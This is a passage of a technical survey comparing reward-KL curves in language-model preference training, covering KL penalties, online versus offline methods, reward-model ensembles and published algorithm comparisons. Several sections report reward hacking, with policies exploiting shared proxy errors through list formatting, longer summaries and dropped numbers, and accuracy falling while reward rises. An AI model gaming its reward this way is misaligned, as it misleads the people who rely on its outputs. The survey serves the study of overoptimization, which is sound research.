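The reward and the reference policy fully determine the ideal frontier, so no method can shift it. A method can only bring its own curve closer to the frontier. PPO and GRPO fell well short of the estimated frontier, so there is room for improvement.

The gold curve can also shift if the proxy, its training data or the reference policy changes. A new reference policy changes both the ideal frontier and the zero point of the KL axis, so curves from different reference policies don't belong on the same plot.

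A curve can appear to shift only because its axes measure something different. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) estimates the KL of PPO by averaging half the square of the log-ratio, because the plain average is noisy and can come out negative. The two estimates agree when the policy has barely changed, but for whole responses with normally distributed log-ratios, a true KL of 16 nats would appear as 144. The paper's PPO runs can therefore be compared with one another, but not with runs from a paper that uses the plain average.

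### Comparing two points

Suppose method A gains 1.0 in reward over the reference policy at 5 nats, and method B gains 1.4 at 12 nats. If A's gain is proportional to √KL, A would reach 1.0 × √(12/5) = 1.55 at 12 nats. The difference of 0.4 is then the sum of 0.55 from movement along A's curve and −0.15 from the shift to B's curve, so B's higher score is not evidence that B is the better method.

This conclusion depends on the square root. The table gives A's gain at 12 nats for several possible curves, all scaled to pass through 1.0 at 5 nats. The two gold curves use Gao and colleagues' formulas, with the same ratio of α to β as the earlier example.

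| Assumed shape of A's curve | A's gain at 12 nats | Shift from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √KL | 1.55 | −0.15 |
| Proportional to log(1 + KL) | 1.43 | −0.03 |
| Gold curve for reinforcement learning | 1.24 | +0.16 |
| Flat after 5 nats | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Gold curve for best-of-n | 0.86 | +0.54 |

The square root is a reasonable guess if the vertical axis shows the reward that training optimizes, but not if it shows gold reward, which may have peaked before 12 nats.

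The penalty coefficients give some evidence that doesn't depend on the curve's shape, as long as the vertical axis shows the reward used in training. With β = 0.05, A scores 1.0 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75 on the training objective and B scores 1.4 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.80. If A was trained with this β, B does better on A's objective, so A stopped short of its optimum. If B was trained with β = 0.1, A scores 0.5 on B's objective and B scores only 0.2. This check can reveal a badly optimized run, but it can't show which method has the higher curve.

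If B's run saved a checkpoint near 5 nats, comparing it directly with A is better than guessing the shape of the curves. However, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn in *Helping or Herding?* that a checkpoint from the middle of a run may have less reward than longer training would reach at the same KL. They trained roughly to convergence at each of several penalty coefficients and plotted only the final policies. Comparing A's final policy with a checkpoint from the middle of B's run could therefore favor A.

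A straight line between two measured policies is a safe lower estimate of the reward a method can reach. Picking one of the two policies at random for each response gives the average of their rewards, and the KL of this mixture is at most the average of their KLs. This guarantee does not extend beyond the last measured point.

When two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and a fair summary states where they cross and which method is ahead on each side. When the curves cover separate ranges of KL, the comparison is undecided until someone extends one of them. Even a method with more gold reward at a lower KL hasn't necessarily shifted the curve, because the other method may have passed its peak and might have done just as well if training had stopped earlier.

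### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty shifts the gold curve. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty coefficients. The penalty moved the proxy curve towards the ideal frontier, but the gold curves coincided, so the gold reward at a given KL did not depend on the coefficient. The penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier in training, much like early stopping.

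If the proxy's errors are only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold curve should have risen too. Since the penalty only widened the gap between the two rewards, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

The evidence for early stopping comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". When a reader asked whether they had quantified the equivalence, they replied that they had only observed that the curves overlapped, and that they were less confident in this result than in the paper's others. They also had no data at hand on whether a penalized model and an early-stopped model at the same KL resemble each other. Two policies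 can have the same KL and average gold reward but answer particular prompts differently.

If the result holds, choosing β amounts to choosing where on the gold curve to stop. The penalty would still be convenient, because a penalized run tends to settle near a final KL on its own, while someone has to stop an unpenalized run at the right moment.

### Different offline losses, similar curves

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern in offline training. They compared six losses on a summarization task, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each loss, they tried a wide range of penalty coefficients, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used as the gold standard, compared each checkpoint's summaries with those of a fixed policy.

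For all six losses, the win rate rose to a similar peak at a similar KL and then fell. Runs with different values of β also formed one curve, and Tang and colleagues write that the points "piece together seamlessly" from one β to the next. With DPO, runs at β = 100 stayed near the reference policy, while runs at β = 0.01 easily reached high KLs and poor win rates. Different values of β can therefore reach the same KL and win rate after different lengths of training, although a β of about 1 gave DPO the best results over training as a whole.

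IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it did best at a β of about 1, while most of the other losses did best at about 10. Comparing all the losses at β = 1 could therefore make one look better than the others even though their curves nearly coincide.

The formulas explain part of the difference. Close to the reference policy, a loss f with coefficient β behaves like IPO with coefficient β·|f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 1/2 for DPO, so DPO needs twice IPO's β to stay equally close. But that doesn't account for a tenfold difference, and the exponential loss has the same ratio as IPO yet was among the losses that did best near 10. Tang and colleagues point to the losses' behavior at large margins, which IPO penalizes but DPO and the exponential loss do not.

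At large β, the squared loss also led to smaller KLs than most other losses. This fits the earlier suggestion that IPO's apparent robustness in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues was partly movement along the curve. However, the curves consist of scattered checkpoints, which could hide a small shift.

Two 2025 papers found similar behavior in newer methods when they varied the penalty coefficient to obtain reward-KL curves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports nearly the same curves for its algorithm as for PPO, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* likens the penalty in its variant of DPO to early stopping.

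### Correcting for length

Models trained with DPO tend to produce increasingly long responses, because people comparing responses often favor longer ones. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with and without a length correction in the objective. This correction in effect changes the reward the policy optimizes, so it can also change the gold curve.

The correction changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL, and the correction may even have made overoptimization worse. At low KL, the corrected model won fewer comparisons than the ordinary one, although it did better when the win rate was adjusted for length. Which model is better therefore depends on the KL budget and on whether the vertical axis shows the raw or the length-adjusted win rate.

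Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone predicted a response's log-ratio to the reference policy, and found that it did so better for smaller models and smaller KL budgets. DPO may therefore learn to write longer responses before it learns subtler features of quality. If the judge also favors longer responses, this would explain why the correction lowered the win rate most clearly at low KL.

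### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a result that looks more like a true shift. They trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, and regularly replaced the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. In theory, these resets only move the policy along the ideal frontier. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so i rounds give the tilted policy for a coefficient of β/i.

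A one-billion-parameter Pythia model earned more gold reward with resets than with any fixed β, with KL measured from the original model. Its win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by the gold model, was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested, but the third, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a win rate of 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

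Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the long training between resets, which leads to flatter optima where small changes to the model matter less. In a run they examined closely, the proxy also became more accurate on the policy's responses as training settled. The theory assumes that every round reaches its optimum, so it can't rule out such an effect. But resets also need many more training steps, and some of the improvement may come from those extra steps.

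### Averaging several reward models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that improving the reward addresses its errors more directly than limiting KL does. One way to do this is to use an ensemble of reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

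With best-of-12,500 and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. Since n is the same, the usual formula gives the same KL, so the gain is a shift of the curve. But the comparison is at the far end of the curve, where a single proxy may already be past its peak, so the difference between the two peaks could be much smaller. With noisy labels, averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious ways of combining them did not.

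In PPO with noisy labels, a single proxy needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which considerably reduced the final gold reward. The two cautious ensembles needed only 0.01, with no notable loss of reward. If the penalty works like early stopping, the single-proxy run avoided a decline in gold reward only by staying at a low KL, while the ensembles let the policy reach a higher KL before the decline began.

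Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and paid more attention to how the reward models differed. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles drawn from a single run. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries and three-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate over the starting policy was 90% for ensembles from different runs, 87.3% for ensembles from a single run, and 85.3% for a single reward model. Ensembles from different runs also gave better reward-KL curves in reinforcement learning.

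Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that PPO reached about the same gold reward with one reward model that had three output layers as with three separate reward models.

### Errors that reward models share

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, averaging reward models can remove the damage from proxy errors altogether. As the number n of reward models grows, the optimal policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy optimized the gold reward directly, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

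For bounded rewards and a fixed β, the proof first bounds the loss in gold reward by a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. Averaging n independent errors with mean zero then divides that root-mean-square error by √n.

The mean-zero assumption is very strong. It requires the errors of different reward models to cancel on average for every response, which rules out any mistake that all the models tend to make. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this and leave systematic bias to future work.

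Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what happens when errors are correlated. If J reward models each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, this approaches ρσ², not zero. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of reward models is only as good as two with independent errors.

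The table shows the effect on the gold curve in the earlier example, where the gold reward and each proxy's error are independent and normal with variance 1. The gold gains are calculated at a KL of eight nats.

| Reward models averaged | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 4.00 | 3.27 |

Ensembles shift the gold curve upwards in both columns, but with correlated errors the gain never reaches the ideal value of 4. The example is also too favorable, because its errors are unrelated to quality and the gold curve never falls. Eisenstein and colleagues found more harmful shared errors. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against an ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy,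 summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models encouraged the same habits, so averaging them didn't help.

Disagreement between the reward models can't reveal such errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a response that really is that much better. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore does not correct shared errors. Detecting them requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is a single stronger judge, its noise looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges whose errors are independent.

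Combining different families of models may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average judgment of the Qwen model itself and three frozen models from other families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

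## Online and offline training compared at equal KL

Offline methods such as DPO learn from a fixed set of responses, while online methods keep sampling new ones from the current model. Offline training is simpler and takes less compute, so it would be the obvious choice if both gave the same curve. Several groups have tested whether online training gives a higher curve, and this claimed shift has been studied more closely than any other.

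### Why a tie seems plausible

An advantage for online training would be more surprising in RLHF than in most reinforcement learning. An agent that keeps playing a game keeps receiving true scores. In RLHF, a proxy usually scores the new responses, and it was trained on the same comparisons that the offline method uses directly, so sampling more responses adds no information about what people prefer.

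Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned this argument into a theorem. Online training fits a reward model to the comparisons and then optimizes toward that model's tilted policy. The tilted policy's log-ratios determine the reward differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO can fit the same comparisons by adjusting the log-ratios directly. If the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions, and both methods reach their optimum, the two methods produce the same policy.

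With real networks and real training, online and offline methods can perform differently. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs an example in which the policy has one adjustable parameter, limited to values between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles on a value between 0 and 2, while online DPO reaches 4 and earns more true reward.

### One loss, two sources of responses

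In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the source of the responses and kept the IPO loss the same. The four datasets were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Chat Arena, which pairs answers from different chatbots. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled every pair.

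The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters on these pairs. The online method used them to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then judged pairs of responses from the current policy. Both policies started from the same supervised model. The gold model measured each checkpoint's win rate against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts, and the budget was KL from the starting model.

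The online and offline curves both rose and then fell, as offline curves had in other experiments. On all four datasets, the online curve was generally higher at equal KL and had a higher peak. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

The online runs all used one learning rate, one β and 4,000 training steps. The offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β, and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps. Pooling favors the offline method by giving it more chances to find a good setting and to score well by luck, since each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. The true gap is therefore probably at least as large as the plots show. The online hyperparameters had some advantage on summarization, because they came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for that task, but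 Tang and colleagues didn't tune them for the other three tasks.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already reported a higher reward-KL curve for DPO with rounds of online data than for offline DPO. That comparison is less controlled than Tang and colleagues', because the online rounds also collected new preference labels, and Tang and colleagues' online method had no such extra information.

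### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them, again pooling several settings. On three of the four datasets, the result was hardly better than ordinary offline training, so neither coverage nor the proxy's labels can explain the whole gap. On Chat Arena, though, the shuffled data came close to matching online training. A little shuffling did no harm on any task, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

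Poor data was another possible explanation for the gap. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these better responses improved the starting model only slightly. Standard theory predicts that offline training will produce a better policy than the one that generated the data, but it assumes that the data cover every possible response.

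A policy's log-ratios can be used to classify which of two responses is preferable. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy on the training pairs, while the proxies reached 70% to 90%. But more accurate offline policies didn't have noticeably higher win rates, and online policies wrote better responses than offline ones even though they classified the original pairs slightly worse than chance.

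The loss helps explain this result. It depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and offline training often widened that margin by making both less probable, with the rejected response falling further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which may be good or bad. The size of this effect varies with the model and the data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that both probabilities fell in a small Pythia model. The preferred responses became more probable in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs that differed more.

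Tang and colleagues tested whether such contrastive losses caused the online advantage by trying a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. The advantage remained on two of three tasks and disappeared on the third, Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage seems to matter more here than with IPO.

Finally, they trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly as the policies grew. Offline training on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of three tasks. These trends are based on the 90th percentile of each method's win rates across all KL values, so they describe how high the curves reach rather than the gap at equal KL.

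None of the five explanations alone accounts for the gap. But the exceptions all involve coverage, so coverage may well explain part of the gap, especially for larger models.

### Offline data close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues found that the choice of offline data made a large difference. They compared the original dataset with three new ones, which paired responses from different stages of training. Datasets with at least one response that came from the starting model, or was close to its usual output, gave better curves than datasets from later policies. A larger quality gap between paired responses did not help by itself.

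The original dataset was already close to the starting model, which had learned to imitate its responses. Pairing responses from the starting model with responses from an online policy after 800 steps gave no consistent improvement over that dataset. Offline training data should therefore stay close to the starting model, even if responses farther from it are better. Comparing two responses that a model would rarely write probably teaches it little about the ones it does write. Online training avoids this problem throughout, because its data change with the model.

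### Regularization that depends on the samples

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* attributes much of the gap to weak regularization on offline data. Let ρ be the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference policy minus the rejected response's. Close to the reference policy, a loss f is approximately

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ².

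The middle term increases the margin, and the squared term limits it. When both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of ρ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the loss contains a real KL penalty. When the responses come from a fixed dataset, this is true only near the reference policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10, and the dataset compares only A with B. If training changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the KL is 1.76 nats. But A and B have become less probable by the same factor, so ρ and the squared term are still zero. Online sampling would also produce pairs that include C, for which ρ² is about 19, and the penalty would pull the policy back toward the reference policy.

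The paper's remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by

[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

These importance weights make the average over offline pairs equal to the average over pairs from the current policy, provided that the reference policy generated the data and can produce every response the current policy can. The weights can become extreme. If every token in a pair of 100-token responses becomes 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 17,000. The method therefore caps the weights, and a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate on summarization.

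The researchers tested weighted DPO on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. On summarization with β = 0.01, most other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. Weighted DPO settled at a √KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats), and its win rate kept improving or stayed flat. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses over those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 6.33%, ahead of DPO's 5.81% but behind χPO's 6.85%.

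These results are stronger evidence that the weights help than that the explanation for why they help is correct. The average weight fell during training as the dataset's responses became less probable, so the updates shrank and training nearly stopped on its own. This early stopping could account for much of the benefit. The experiments also include no online run, so they don't show how much of the online–offline gap the weights close.

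Work on reinforcement learning for reasoning gives another reason for caution. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that out-of-date responses produce heavy-tailed importance weights, so a few responses dominate each update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that explicit KL penalties can also have the wrong gradient when responses are out of date. All four versions of the penalty in that paper had this bias, but training was still stable with two of them, so a biased penalty can be good enough in practice.

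### Is regularization the whole explanation?

Swamy and colleagues doubt it. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both online and offline. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and paired the best with the worst. Online training scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

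They didn't compare the methods at equal KL, so some of this advantage could come from moving further along the same curve. However, adding an online round after offline DPO also improved an objective that combines fit to the comparisons with a KL penalty, so a higher KL is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

Swamy and colleagues argue against the regularization account by citing earlier studies in which an explicit KL penalty didn't fully close the gap between DPO and online methods. They also note that their own online and offline runs used the same regularizer. This second argument is weak, because the importance-sampling paper predicts that the same formula will regularize less well on offline data.

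Their own explanation for online training's advantage is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules, while offline training has to search among all policies. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing.

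They tested this prediction in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, so a judge would effectively have to know that summary. Better coverage could also explain the first result, since a few samples cover a much larger share of the plausible summaries when they are only two words long, but it is a less natural explanation for the second.

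Another of their experiments supports the idea that nearby data matters. When all the original pairs came from the starting model and GPT-4o labeled them, a round of online DPO from that model only matched offline DPO. A round that started from the offline-trained model still improved that model. New samples may therefore matter mainly after the model has moved away from its original data.

### How fresh the samples need to be

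The value of new samples also depends on how often the starting model writes the best responses. Tajwar and colleagues trained models with PPO on responses of varying freshness. Fresher samples gave better results when very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, earned the highest reward. Freshness made little difference when the reward was highest for responses of average length. This might explain why the online advantage varied between Tang and colleagues' datasets, though they didn't test it.

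In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a clear gap with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained separate models for mathematics and for following instructions. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
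| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, training reached 58.9% even when the sampling model was updated only every 100 steps. For instruction following, the same interval made training unstable. The good results with slightly old samples agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. But Lanchantin and colleagues did not report KL, and some of their runs updated the reference policy along with the sampling model, which weakens the pull towards the original model. The table therefore confirms a gap in final scores but doesn't show how much of it comes from a shift in the curve of reward against KL.

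A much narrower comparison, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), found that offline DPO with a weak KL penalty often failed to produce the required output format, while online GRPO was more stable. The methods differed in more than the source of the responses, because GRPO also explicitly penalized format errors.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that online training of Llama 3 8B gave win rates on instruction following 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training did. Two changes to the offline method removed this difference without sampling new responses: regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent version of the model, and limiting how much each token's probability ratio can influence training. The changes worked only if the offline responses were already fairly probable under the starting model, which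 again suggests that it matters how close the data is to the model. A plot at equal KL would show whether the changes raise the offline curve or mainly let the model move further along it.

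## Published claims that a new algorithm gives more reward at the same KL

Papers that introduce a training method often show its reward-KL curve lying above an older method's. Such a plot is evidence that the new method gives more reward at the same KL if the two curves cover the same range of KL and the older method is tuned well enough that its curve shows the best it can do. Published comparisons usually meet the first condition, but few meet the second.

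### DPO against PPO on a known reward

The best-known claim comes from the paper that introduced DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and also labeled the pairs of continuations from which DPO learned. The researchers ran PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They also ran two simpler methods and versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly instead of through a learned reward model. They plotted true reward against KL for checkpoints from every run.

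DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO trained on the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues stress that DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, which makes the gap surprising.

The two methods share an optimum only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the worse continuation sometimes wins. Here the continuation with the higher classifier score always won. With such labels, a wider margin always lowers DPO's loss, so the penalty coefficient alone doesn't determine the final KL, which also depends on how long the model is trained.

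Still, if DPO earned more than PPO at the same KL, then PPO was below the ideal frontier for the classifier's score, even when it optimized that score directly. The gap must come from PPO's optimization, which fits the large shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues later measured.

The plot therefore supports switching from this PPO setup to DPO, but it is weaker evidence about PPO in general. Rafailov and colleagues normalized the rewards and tuned one version of PPO further, but the four target KLs mainly changed how far PPO moved from the reference model, not how well it learned. On a similar sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues had closed most of PPO's gap to the frontier by training much longer.

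The paper's other comparisons don't hold KL equal. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, with DPO sampled at temperature 0.25 and PPO at 0, people chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities of the responses, and so the KL, which makes it even harder to tell whether DPO shifted the curve or moved along it.

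### Changing how PPO learns

PPO's shortfall also leaves room for better online methods. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from a weakness in how PPO uses learned rewards. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, but it does change PPO's updates, because PPO's value model has to learn the constant.

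Their method, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and, apart from clipping and a correction for slightly old samples, follows the average of

½ · [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] · ∇ log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)].

The constant cancels in the first bracket, and the method needs no value model. The gradient makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, in proportion to the difference in their rewards.

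Wu and colleagues tested P3O on Reddit summaries with a six-billion-parameter model and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with one- and six-billion-parameter models. They plotted the reward model's score against KL from the supervised model after every 500 updates. They ran DPO online, using the reward model to label pairs of responses from the current policy. On summaries, P3O had the best curve, and DPO had 25% more KL at the same reward. On dialogues, P3O's curves were above those of PPO and DPO, with rewards 0.1 to 0.3 higher.

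The size of P3O's advantage over DPO at equal KL depends on the shape of their curves. Wu and colleagues found that straight lines fitted the summarization curves well. If those lines start at the reference policy, DPO gained 80% as much reward as P3O at the same KL. If the curves followed a square root, DPO would have gained 89% as much.

Straight lines would also mean that all three methods used KL inefficiently during training, since a random mixture of the starting and final models would get at least as much reward at the same KL as the checkpoints in between.

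Wu and colleagues report that online DPO reached a higher reward than PPO but used KL less efficiently, whereas in the sentiment experiment DPO used KL more efficiently than PPO. The two experiments differ in where DPO's responses came from, whether the vertical axis shows true or proxy reward, and how PPO was set up. Their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that DPO doesn't always have the higher curve.

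Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves toward its final target without ensuring that each step gains as much reward as possible for its KL. Their curves consist of successive checkpoints, so this would lower DPO's curve even if its final policies were just as good. Training to convergence at several penalty coefficients would test this explanation. P3O also had a small advantage because it came in two versions with different clipping rules, and the summarization plot shows only the more efficient one.

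A higher proxy reward may not mean better responses, either. On dialogues, DPO's highest-reward checkpoint won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O's when the reward model judged, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did. DPO's KL was considerably higher, so we would expect this drop if the reward model became less reliable further from the reference policy.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the timing of the reward instead. PPO normally receives the reward model's score only after the last token, which makes it hard to learn which tokens deserve the credit. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), uses the reward model's attention weights, which show how much each token contributed to its final calculation. Token i receives

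c · aᵢ · r,

where r is the score of the whole response, aᵢ is the token's share of the attention, and c is between 0 and 1. The last token also receives the remaining (1 − c) · r.

The attention shares add up to 1, so the total reward for a response is still r. ABC therefore does not change the optimal policy or the ideal frontier.

When Chan and colleagues plotted reward against KL during training, ABC got a higher reward than plain PPO at almost every KL. Plain PPO's path bent back because its KL rose too far and then fell as training converged. A path like this passes through the same KL twice, and a fair comparison uses the higher of the two rewards. The overshoot may come partly from the KL control, since all the methods had the same KL target and an adaptive penalty can take many updates to adjust when the policy changes quickly.

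Part of ABC's advantage is that training fails less often. When Chan and colleagues made a small model write longer film reviews, more of the plain PPO runs collapsed, but the successful ones did about as well as runs with short reviews. An average that includes collapsed runs can be well below the curve of the successful runs. Chan and colleagues say they did not search extensively for settings that might have prevented the failures.

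ABC's higher average reward during training is even weaker evidence, because faster learning alone can raise it. On the film reviews, the average was 8.32 for ABC and 7.21 for plain PPO. On the Reddit summaries, it was 9.18 for ABC and 9.03 for PPO, a difference within the margin of error. The KL plot supports a shift, but only relative to PPO with the settings used there.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* has a better design for this purpose, and it found no clear difference. Its algorithm, KLQ, trains the model to predict the reward still to come, minus future KL penalties, after each possible next token. It writes this prediction as

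penalty coefficient × the token's log-ratio to the reference policy + a learned value for the text so far.

Fitting the predictions to the outcomes of sampled responses therefore also updates the policy. The paper proves that these updates match the updates of a modified version of PPO, so similar curves are not surprising.

The researchers trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. They varied the penalty coefficient and plotted the reward and KL of each final policy on held-out prompts, which avoids comparing checkpoints from the middle of runs. The two algorithms had nearly the same curves on both tasks, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining differences to noise.

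The default settings had been tuned for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning. The experiment also had few repeated runs, so it could have missed a small shift in either direction.

A language model judge did prefer KLQ's responses at every penalty coefficient. KLQ could have improved true quality in a way that the reward model does not measure. But each win rate comes from only 32 prompts, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, which gives a standard error of roughly six to nine percentage points. The same prompts were used at every coefficient, so the repeated wins are not independent evidence. The judge also compared policies with the same penalty coefficient, and those policies may have had different KLs.

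### Eight offline losses after wide tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned the competing methods much more thoroughly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared DPO with seven other offline methods, all starting from the same supervised model. Two of the seven, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β and combined preference training with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers separated the two stages and gave both methods a β.

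The eight methods fall into two families. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT have pointwise losses, which use separate terms to raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected response's score.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with four learning rates. They plotted win rate against KL from the reference model, using the best learning rate for each β. A language model judged the wins, so the vertical axis is closer to gold reward than to the proxy reward in the PPO comparisons. The table gives the range of each family's best scores.

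| Model and task | Pairwise methods | Pointwise methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.6–11.4% | 10.3–10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8–28.3% | 20.8–23.2% |

With the three-billion-parameter model, pairwise and pointwise methods did not clearly differ on either task, although ASFT did somewhat worse on summaries. With the eight-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 percentage points on average. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest difference, so a random grouping would produce it with probability 1 in 70.

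Scores within the pairwise family differed by at most 1.4 points, and each had a standard error of about 0.8. The two families' scores also formed separate groups on benchmarks for Mistral 7B and in mathematics for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

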